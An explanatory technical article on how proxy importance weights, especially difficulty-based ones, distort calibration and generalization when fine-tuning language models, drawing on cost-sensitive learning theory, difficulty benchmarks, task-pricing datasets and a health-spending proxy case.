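# How Proxy Importance Weights Distort Calibration and Generalization in Fine-Tuned Models

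## What does it mean to weight training examples by their value?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which often follows, they train it on a smaller set of examples that each pair a prompt with the response they want. In both stages, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model did on an example. The usual loss is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 if it is 0.1.

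Ordinarily, every example counts equally during training. An importance weight is a number that multiplies the loss of one example or token. Developers use these weights when they think some examples matter more than others. The ideal weight would be the example's value, meaning how much a correct answer is worth or how much harm an error does. But developers rarely know the value, so they use a proxy weight, which is computed from something correlated with value, most often difficulty.

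### The weighted objective

With weights, the quantity that training tries to minimize is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and wᵢ for its weight. The algorithm follows the gradient, the set of slopes that gives the change in loss for a small change in each parameter. The gradient of the weighted sum is Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, so doubling one weight doubles that example's pull on the parameters and leaves the pull of the others alone. A second copy of the example in the data set would do exactly the same to the sum. Multiplying all the weights by one constant leaves the best parameters where they were, so at the optimum only the ratios between weights matter.

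Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, hold that an example with weight h should count as h ordinary examples. They point out that the usual shortcut, multiplying the gradient by h, only approximates this duplication when training takes one example at a time. Suppose a model predicts 0 where the target is 1, with a squared loss of ½(prediction − target)² and a step size of 0.5. Four copies in a row move the prediction to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, because the slope shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. One step with the gradient multiplied by four moves it to 2, as far from the target as it began. The two methods agree if the copies are in the same batch, because the algorithm adds up their gradients before updating the model. Otherwise, they nearly agree when steps are small but diverge when weights are large.

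Commercial fine-tuning services offer weighting as a routine setting. According to Together AI's *Data preparation* guide, a user can add a "weight" field containing any non-negative number to any line of the training file, and the service multiplies the loss on that example's tokens by that number. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* page (cross-entropy is another name for log loss here) shows two lines of code that multiply each token's negative log-probability by its weight and add up the results. Baseten's *Loss functions* page describes the same multiplication, in which a weight of 0 drops a token from the loss. Users supply the weights and can get them from any source.

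### Why errors deserve different weights

A spam filter does more harm by discarding a genuine email than by letting an advertisement through. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with rare classes, uses this example to introduce cost-sensitive learning, which measures errors by their expected cost instead of counting them.

Weighting examples matters only when the model has to make errors on some of them. If a model can reach the lowest possible loss on every example at once, doing so minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights, even if some errors are worse than others.

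*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a model that must make errors. A trigram model, a type dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue "her mind", and the same prompt beginning with "He" should continue "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the trigram model cannot tell them apart, and if they are equally common it errs at least half the time.

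Now suppose that an error on the first prompt is three times as bad, and give that prompt a weight of 3. The weighted log loss is −3 log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "her", and it is lowest at p = 3/4. Without weights, the model gave the two words equal probability. If the weighted model always picks the likelier word, it picks "her", and all its errors fall on the second prompt. A large modern model has far more capacity than a trigram model, but limited data and training time still force it to make compromises.

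### Why proxies stand in for value

It is hard to put a number on how bad an error is. *Imbalanced classification* describes the task as "sometimes difficult or immoral". Kalai and colleagues discuss penalties for wrong answers on tests of language models. They say the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but dismiss this as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

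Labeling examples by value takes a lot of work. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned an economic value to each of 100 office tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, which they selected from 1,715 proposals by office workers. They used a practitioner's explicit price where one existed and otherwise combined expert estimates, so even here the value label (a recorded estimate of value) is what they call a "task price proxy". The median was $5.11. The labels affected how models compared, since the model with the highest average score did not necessarily succeed on the most valuable tasks. But fine-tuning sets are much larger. Three in common use hold about 1,000, 52,000 and 326,000 prompt-response pairs, and few developers would pay experts to price each one.

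An example's difficulty is the probability that a given solver fails it, and it is much easier to estimate than the example's value. If the answer can be checked, one can let the solver try several times and count the successes. The solver might be a person, a set of other models or the model in training, and the choice matters. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) notes that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for language models, and the reverse. It adds that common shortcuts, such as asking a person or another model to judge how hard a question looks, are subjective. None of these measures necessarily follows value closely.

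Rarity is another stand-in for value. The same review suggests setting the penalty for an error to 1 on the common class and to the ratio of common to rare cases on the rare class. If 1% of cases are rare, an error on one of them counts 99 times as much, regardless of how much harm it does.

### Three kinds of weight

Proxy weights differ in what they depend on, and their effect on a model's probabilities turns largely on this.

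An input-only weight depends only on the question, not the answer. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the classic case, in which the mix of questions differs between training and use, but the right answers to any given question stay the same. Each question's weight is then its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the training data. If legal questions make up 10% of the training set and 30% of expected use, each one gets a weight of 3.

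An answer-dependent weight varies with the answer, even for the same question. In the spam filter, for example, a developer might give a weight of 10 to every email whose correct label is "genuine" and 1 to every email whose correct label is "spam". Two copies of the same newsletter, one wanted by its recipient and one not, would then have different weights. The rarity rule is also answer-dependent, since the class is the answer.

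A model-dependent weight comes from the model's loss or probability on the example, so it changes as the model learns. Boosting, an older method that trains a series of simple classifiers, weights each example according to how well the earlier rounds classified it. Another scheme shrinks the weight of examples the model already gets right with high confidence. If the weight is one minus the probability on the correct answer, an example with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and an example with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8.

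A weight based on difficulty can be input-only, model-dependent, or answer-dependent. It is input-only if it uses a failure rate recorded once for each question, from human test-takers or a fixed set of models. It is model-dependent if the failure rate comes from the model being trained and is updated during training. If a developer gives extra weight to answers that solvers rarely reach, the weight is answer-dependent, though it may still be labeled "difficulty".

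### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration should be a primary target in training and evaluation. The paper considers the stakes highest for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, because one miscalibrated decision can affect later steps.

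Log loss pushes toward calibration because it is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. If an answer is right with probability q and the model reports p, the expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. This guarantee applies to the best possible predictor, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that real models come from restricted families unlikely to contain it. They prove that a model is still close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much. Kalai and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining. In both arguments, examples count in proportion to how often they occur, and importance weights change that proportion.

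After fine-tuning, the agreement is often poor. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models, most of them since superseded, several sets of questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. One set, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years. The last two rows use the true probability, taken from US life tables, in place of accuracy.

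| Answers | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All question sets | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| LifeEval, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| LifeEval, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The one-year version is the hardest for any solver, since even the best guess is rarely that close. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but accuracy fell much further, so the models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. An average over all questions partly hides this, so anyone who trains with difficulty weights needs to check calibration at each level of difficulty.

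The models stated these confidences in words, whereas log loss acts on token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could compare the two measures for three models, and found them about equally well calibrated.

The Brier score measures the quality of a set of probabilities as the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If q is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what the model reports, so the score is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when p equals q. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 private four-choice questions. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The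 best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower score as better calibration, which is not quite right. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.1875, because the second term, q(1 − q), penalizes not knowing the answer. So a change in Brier score after weighted fine-tuning may come from better knowledge, from better calibration or from both, and it takes a second measure to separate them. The usual one is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Its drawback is that the result depends on the choice of bins.

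### Generalization

Generalization is a model's performance on examples it did not train on. These may be new examples of the same kind, examples of different difficulty, or different tasks. Different tasks are the hardest test, and often the one developers care about.

Weights can change performance on tasks outside the training set even when they have nothing to do with value. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) varied only the weight on the prompt's tokens and the weight on the response's tokens, which conventional fine-tuning sets to 0 and 1. They trained 525 versions across five models and three data sets, then scored them on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation. The conventional setting never had the best average, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55%. That figure overstates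 the gain, because the best of 35 settings was chosen using the same benchmarks that measured the gain. Individual gains ranged from under 1% to 20%, and there was no obvious way to predict which model would benefit.

When weights stand in for value, we need to check whether the model's probabilities still match observed frequencies and whether the tasks that improve are the ones worth improving. A model can pass one check and fail the other. In the trigram example, the weight of 3 moved the errors to the prompt where they matter less, as intended, but the model now puts 75% on a word that is right half the time. If a bad proxy had put that weight on the other prompt, the model would be just as miscalibrated, and its errors would fall where they matter most.

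## How closely does difficulty track value?

A difficulty weight can stand in for value if the measure of difficulty matches how often the model actually fails, and the examples it fails on are worth more than the others.

Suppose a measure of difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's failure rate, and the failure rate has a correlation of 0.5 with value. If the measure is related to value only through the failure rate, its correlation with value is the product, 0.25. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Finding the actual correlation requires comparing the measure with value directly, but most of the evidence compares measures of difficulty with one another.

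### Measures of difficulty disagree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the answers that between 4,354 and 5,870 language models gave to each of six sets of questions on a public leaderboard. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that solver j answers question i correctly is

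P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the solver's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a solver one unit above it has a 73% chance. A fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers at once. At the best fit, the predicted number of correct answers to each question equals the actual number. So if every solver answers every question, the method ranks questions exactly as a plain count of wrong answers would.

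The ranking barely changed when Kordi and colleagues used only a random quarter of the models. It also held for two newer models outside the pool, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. So the measure does capture how often models like these fail.

It had little to do with the usual measures of difficulty for people, which include school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question or answer. Most rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on competition maths problems, and 0.49, for reasoning steps on grade-school word problems. Neither measure was consistent across datasets. The correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08 on the competition problems, and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 on a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions.

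One third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of questions for models, and two large ones, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do was in the easiest tenth.

These low correlations probably overstate how much people and models disagree, for two reasons. First, none of the human measures counts how many people fail a question. A school grade, for example, shows when schools teach a topic. Second, the competition problems all came from the top difficulty level of their data set, which leaves little variation for any measure to detect.

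Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, had 35 models answer 2,000 maths questions, each rated for difficulty on a scale meant for human competitors. The models' average accuracy at each rating level fell as the rating rose, with a correlation of −0.52. But averaging hides the differences between questions at the same level. Question by question, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the models' error rate. This second figure is more relevant here because importance weights apply to single examples. It also depends on which models take the test, and fell to 0.28 when difficulty was estimated from the Qwen family alone.

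Difficulty for people and for models also overlaps partly when whole tasks are compared. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave people and nine language models the same classification, ranking and text-similarity tasks in several languages. Human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The tasks also used different scoring scales, which could produce some correlation even if difficulty did not match.

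Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from earlier studies of language models scoring schoolchildren's short written answers. Difficulty for people, measured by how well human scorers agreed with each other, had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the easiest questions for human scorers were the hardest for models. The 890 results cover only ten exam questions, though, so the analysis could have missed a modest relation.

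### When a high failure rate means something else

A high failure rate sometimes comes from a bad answer key. In one of El Assadi and colleagues' tasks, two people sorted academic papers into groups by subject, and their groupings agreed no better than chance. They scored 49.2 out of 100 against the official grouping, while the best model scored 84.6. Many of the papers fit several subjects equally well, so El Assadi and colleagues blame the task rather than the people. The task looks hard by human failure rate, but it contains little worth learning.

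Wrong answer keys have the same effect on a smaller scale. In the hardest tenth of the grade-school word problems, Kordi and colleagues found five questions with the wrong official answer, a little under 4%. These errors are too few to explain why that tenth is hard, but weighting by difficulty would give the five questions some of the largest weights in the data set.

### Asking a model how hard a question is

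Developers could avoid this testing by asking a language model to judge difficulty. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Take Out Your Calculators*, using 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the US national school assessment, which publishes the share of students who answered each one correctly. They asked ten open models what percentage of students would get each question right. The correlations between the models' estimates and the real percentages ranged from −0.139 to 0.137, close to guessing. For GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.15.

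Having the models act as students worked much better. Acquaye and colleagues had each model answer every question in the role of 300 students at four skill levels, and counted the correct answers. The combined results of three models reached correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. These figures are somewhat inflated because the three models were the top performers on the same questions. Models that were better at maths tended to simulate students less well. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 92% of the questions correctly but was poor at reproducing students' results. The method is also limited for fine-tuning because it estimates how often students fail, not how often the model in training fails.

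A model's activations may contain information about difficulty that the model does not give when asked. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict problem difficulty from a model's internal activations. On contest maths problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty calculated from human contestants' results. On grade-school problems, where difficulty was calculated from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

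Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. But the human and model ratings cover different questions, and that difference could explain the gap instead. Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked one small model through reinforcement learning. As it improved, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model difficulty became less accurate. This may be because difficulty scores taken from a fixed set of models go out of date as the model in training overtakes them.

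### How people put a price on a task

To test whether difficulty tracks value, one needs value labels, and the ways of producing them differ a good deal.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI set of 1,320 work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Each task's dollar value is the average estimate of the hours it takes, multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. *SWE-Lancer*, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, uses real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, and each job's value is the amount it paid.

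Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, used job advertisements from another freelance site. They took the midpoint of each client's budget range as the price, then trained a regression model to predict that price from the job's top five skill tags. The model accounted for about 65% of the variation in price (an R-squared of about 0.65). They used the predicted price as the label. The table lists these three alongside OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the office tasks priced by Zhou and colleagues.

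| Task set | Tasks | Source of the value label | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Hours × median wage | $8.53 to $32,029, median $147 |
| SWE-Lancer | Over 1,400 | Payment for the job | About $50 to $32,000 |
| Noever and McKee | 1,115 | Prediction from skill tags | About $50 to over $5,000, median about $250 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 | Stated price or expert estimates | Median $5.11 |

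The predicted prices are the weakest of these labels. They miss about a third of the variation in price, and two jobs with the same tags get nearly the same price however much they differ. Noever and McKee also simplified the jobs so that a program could check the answers. An advertisement for a federated-learning feature in a phone app, for example, would become a request to write a single algorithm, but the price still reflects the original job. Their reported total of $1.6 million is also inconsistent with their average price of $306, which implies about $341,000 for 1,115 tasks.

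GDPval's labels are more careful, since several reviewers checked each estimate of hours. But they measure the cost of the labor a correct answer would replace, not the harm a wrong answer would do. Two tasks that each take an accountant four hours have the same value, even if an error in one is harmless and an error in the other leads to a fine.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes, which are disproportionately expensive in some fields. They had experts rate a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 lost to a human professional, and the experts judged about 3% of these failures catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

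### Do harder tasks pay more?

GDPval offers some indirect evidence that more valuable tasks are harder for models. Models came closest to the professionals on tasks of under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. The value label is proportional to hours, so longer tasks are also worth more. But much of this relation comes from the label's formula, which assumes that an hour's work in a given occupation is always worth the same.

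Even if difficulty ranked tasks perfectly by value, weights based on it could still be far off, because training responds to the ratios between weights. The professionals rated the difficulty of GDPval's tasks from 1 to 5, and at least half of the ratings were 3 or 4. Weights proportional to these ratings could differ by at most a factor of five, but the most valuable task is worth about 3,750 times as much as the least valuable.

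SWE-Lancer allows a rough test, because its payments are for real jobs and do not come from a formula. If a model's success were unrelated to price, its share of the money would be about the same as its share of tasks solved. According to Noever and McKee, the best model in the original tests solved about 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks, in which it chose between proposals, and earned about 40% of the money. Because that share lies between the two success rates, it is consistent with either no relation or a moderate relation between price and failure, depending on how the money divides between the two types of task.

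Some ways of computing a value label guarantee that it will be related to difficulty. Suppose a benchmark divides each task's price by its solve rate. Two tasks that both pay $100 would then have values of $125 and $1,000 if models solve them 80% and 10% of the time. A correct answer is still worth $100 to the buyer in both cases, so the division creates a correlation between the labels and difficulty. Dividing by solve rate does make some sense as a measure of cost, since a task with a 10% solve rate takes ten attempts on average to solve.

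### Difficulty in place of importance

Developers already use difficulty to set training weights. The Chinese company Ant Group, for example, raised the weights on tasks with low pass rates when training Agentar-Fin-R1 (2025), a set of financial language models.

There is a reasonable argument for weighting tasks by difficulty. More training on a task gains nothing if the model already gets it right every time, so effort should go where the model fails. But the expected harm from an attempt is the failure rate multiplied by the harm an error causes, and a difficulty weight includes only the failure rate.

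Suppose a model misreads the currency on 2% of payment orders, and each error costs $5,000 on average. It also gets an obscure question about accounting history wrong 60% of the time, and each error costs $20. Errors then cost an average of $100 per payment order and $12 per history question. Yet a weight equal to the failure rate would give each history question 30 times the weight of each payment order. Log loss already makes a model's parameters respond more to examples it gets wrong, and the weight would add to that emphasis.

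### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

American health care provides a well-measured case of a failed proxy. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs, because costs are on record and sicker people generally cost more.

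The algorithm predicted costs well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care. So Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

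The choice of label caused much of the problem. When the researchers trained models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Spending and need are correlated across the whole population, so the proxy looked safe. Its errors were concentrated in one group, and checking the predictions against actual costs could not reveal them. Difficulty weights could fail in the same way. If a model rarely fails at a whole category of valuable work, such as copying details from medical records, all the weights in that category will be low, and checking them against failure rates will not reveal the problem. Labels based on wages have the same weakness because they measure what employers pay for work, not how much depends on it.

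### Which examples get the wrong weight

Suppose we divide a training set at the median difficulty for the model and at the median value. There are four combinations.

| | Valuable | Trivial |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | High weight, correctly (a diagnosis from conflicting test results) | High weight, wrongly (an obscure trivia question) |
| **Easy** | Low weight, wrongly (a drug allergy stated in a patient's record) | Low weight, correctly (the capital of France) |

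A difficulty proxy gives too little weight to easy, valuable examples and too much to hard, trivial ones. The low weight does no harm if the model always gets the easy, valuable examples right, but it does little to prevent new errors on them when other examples have more influence on training.

The weaker the correlation between difficulty and value, the more examples get the wrong weight. If the two jointly follow a normal distribution, the share of examples with the wrong weight is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That share is half when there is no correlation, a third at 0.5, and still about a fifth at 0.8. In Li and colleagues' maths questions, human ratings and model errors had a correlation of 0.34, which would give a share of 39%.

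## Should value shape the training or only the decision?

A developer with a perfect value label for every example would still have to decide where to use the labels. The developer could use them to weight the training loss, or train without weights and consider value only when deciding how to act on the model's probabilities. Cost-sensitive learning has a well-developed theory of this choice, mostly for classifiers, which sort cases into a few fixed classes.

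### The cost threshold

Take a screening test that gives each patient a probability p of being ill. An alarm is a mistake if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Silence is a mistake if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, compare the two to find the probability above which an alarm is cheaper:

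threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, the test should raise an alarm when the probability of illness is above 0.2. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, the expected loss is 0.7 with an alarm and 1.2 without one, so the test should raise the alarm even though the patient is probably healthy.

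When correct decisions also have a value, the cost of an error is the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $100 payment, the wrong decision is $22 worse than the right one if the payment is legitimate and $120 worse if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds 22/142, or about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is about 4%.

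### Weighting to get the same decisions

Most training methods produce a classifier that picks the more likely class, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) makes such a classifier decide as if its threshold were t. Giving each negative example that weight has the same effect. For a threshold of 0.2, the factor is 1/4. Only the ratio between the two classes' weights matters, so the developer can instead give each positive example a weight of 4.

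Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms and 20 of them are ill. With a weight of 4, the 20 ill patients count as 80, equal to the 80 healthy ones, so the model outputs 0.5, exactly at the threshold. If 30 were ill, the model would output 0.63, and if 10 were ill, 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 with the weights therefore separates the groups in the same way as a threshold of 0.2 without them.

The decisions are the same, but the weighted model now reports 0.5 for a group in which 20% are ill. Anyone who reads that number as a probability will overestimate the risk. Someone might also apply the 0.2 threshold to the weighted scores, not knowing that the training had already accounted for how serious each kind of error is. The test would then raise an alarm for any patient with more than a 1 in 17 chance of being ill.

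Zadrozny, Langford and Abe extended the idea in 2003 to costs that differ from one example to the next. Their method, cost-proportionate weighting, multiplies each example's share of the training data by its cost divided by the average cost. The error rate on the new mix then equals the average misclassification cost per example on the old mix, divided by a constant.

Suppose an error costs $1 on each of 90 examples and $11 on each of the other 10, an average of $2. One classifier gets nine of the $1 examples wrong, for a total cost of $9, and another gets one $11 example wrong. On the original data their error rates are 9% and 1%, so the second classifier ranks higher even though its error costs more. If the examples are resampled in proportion to their error costs, the $1 examples make up 45% of the data and the $11 examples 55%. The error rates become 4.5% and 5.5%, so the classifier with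 the lower total cost ranks higher.

According to Ling and Sheng, Zadrozny and colleagues found that duplicating examples with high misclassification costs made models overfit the repeated cases. They instead kept each example with a probability proportional to its cost, trained on the examples that remained, and combined several models trained on different samples.

This kind of weighting is still in use. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, multiplied the log loss on each bank-account application by the cost of misjudging it. Their system estimates how likely a classifier and each of nine simulated fraud analysts are to judge an application correctly, then assigns applications to maximize the sum of these estimates. It cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

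A weighted score measures the share of a case's expected cost that a reviewer would avoid, so a score of 0.9 can mean a large saving or a small one. This does not matter when choosing the best reviewer for one case. But when good reviewers are scarce, the system must also choose which cases they see, and for that it needs the amount of cost each reviewer would avoid. Multiplying unweighted probabilities by costs would give those amounts.

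### Elkan's advice and the tests of it

Elkan recommended against using his own theorem in most cases. He advised learning probabilities from the training set as given, then applying the costs to the decisions. He argued that rebalancing has little effect on what the standard methods of the time learn. Naive Bayes, for example, models each class separately, so a change in the class mix alters only its estimate of how common each class is. He added that the probabilities may need correcting before anyone applies a threshold. Naive Bayes usually ranks cases correctly but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so he suggested finding its best threshold by experiment.

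Zhao (2007), in *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification*, compared the two approaches on 13 data sets, with one kind of error costing five times as much as the other, the same, or a fifth as much. He plotted the share of positives each classifier caught against the share of negatives it wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. If weighting only moves the threshold, this curve does not change. Weighting hardly changed it for naive Bayes and changed it only slightly for logistic regression and neural networks. For decision trees and two kinds of rule learner, the curves differed a great deal, and each was best near the cost ratio used in training.

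The result for trees seems to contradict Elkan, who expected the balance of classes to have little effect on how a tree grows. But he also warned that pruning, which cuts back a grown tree, is very sensitive to that balance, and he recommended not pruning. Zhao kept his tree learner's default settings, which include pruning, so both may be right. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs all gave classifiers on the same curve, though he compared them in only one domain.

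*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, reports a larger test on nine public data sets covering fraud, marketing, customer loss and credit, in which the cost of an error varied by case. The table gives the average savings, which is the share of the cost of the better blanket rule (always yes or always no) that a model avoids. A perfect model scores 1.

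| Model | Unweighted, cut at 0.5 | Unweighted, threshold set by each case's costs | Weighted, cut at 0.5 | Weighted, threshold set by each case's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Ignoring costs was very expensive. Using them only in training or only in the decision recovered most of the savings, and unweighted training with a threshold for each case gave the best results. Using them in both lost much of the gain, as in the 1-in-17 example.

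The weights also made the probabilities less accurate, raising the average Brier score from 0.07 for all three unweighted models to between 0.13 and 0.16. Vanderschueren and colleagues then recalibrated the weighted models by fitting a curve from their scores to observed frequencies, which brought the Brier scores back to 0.07 or 0.08. When the thresholds were applied to the recalibrated probabilities, the neural network saved 0.36, less than the 0.41 it saved without weights. These were small models trained on tabular data, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

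### When the cost is wrong

Suppose the hospital discovers that a miss costs 2, not 4. If it trained the model without weights, it only has to move the threshold from 0.2 to 1/3. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that if a model can express the true probabilities, one unweighted training run with enough data gives the lowest-cost decisions at every cost ratio.

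The weighted model still raises alarms for everyone with more than a 20% chance of being ill. For a patient at 25%, an alarm now has an expected loss of 0.75 and no alarm has 0.5, so the alarm is wrong. The hospital can retrain with a weight of 2, or keep the model and raise its alarm threshold to 2/3, the score that a weight of 4 produces when the true probability is 1/3. Changing the threshold works only if someone recorded the original weight and each class had a single weight. If every example had a different proxy weight in training, no single threshold will undo a mistake in the weights.

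Using the threshold also helps when several users share a model. One clinic may rate the harm of a miss at 2 and another at 20, and both can use the same probabilities.

### Costs that developers have to estimate

Costs are often as uncertain as the outcomes. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses data from a charity's mailing campaign. A letter costs $0.68, so it is worth sending if the chance of a gift multiplied by its likely size exceeds that. For someone who would give $20, the chance must be above 3.4%, and for someone who would give $10, above 6.8%. The charity therefore needs to estimate both the chance and the size of a gift for everyone on its list.

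The people most likely to give also tend to give less. The charity knows gift sizes only for people who gave, and they are not typical of the list. A model trained only on them will misjudge everyone else. Zadrozny and Elkan corrected for this with a method that the economist James Heckman developed for samples that systematically leave people out. Value labels for fine-tuning have a similar gap, because prices exist mainly for work that someone has already chosen to buy.

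A developer who knows only the likely range of costs can build that range into the loss without biasing the probabilities. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, showed that every proper loss is a mixture of cost-weighted error counts, one for each threshold t. The count at t charges t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. Log loss gives that count a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). If a case is positive and the model reports p, the decision is a miss at every threshold above p, and the charges add up to

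∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ₚ¹ dt/t = −log p

which is the log loss. Equal weight on every threshold gives half the Brier score. Ordinary training therefore already prepares a model for all cost ratios, and a different mixture can emphasize the ones that users are likely to have.

*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) derives losses in this way from probability distributions over the costs. One family of these, the Beta losses, includes log loss and squared error. In the paper's tests on deep networks, training with Beta losses gave lower error costs and higher accuracy than standard choices such as log loss.

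### The case for weighting in training

Applying value only at the decision assumes that someone compares a probability with a threshold, but a text generator has no such step. It picks or samples one token after another. In principle, a developer could sample many answers, estimate how likely each is to be right and how harmful each possible error would be, and choose the answer with the lowest expected harm. For open-ended text this is slow, and few people could list the possible harms. Weighting builds the harms into the model during training, so it needs no extra step when generating text.

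Many value labels would make no difference in the decision rule. A task's price, for example, is the same whatever answer the model gives. If any error on a question incurs a loss of v, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected loss of v(1 − q), so the best choice is always the answer with the highest q, whatever v is. Value of this kind can affect the answers only through training.

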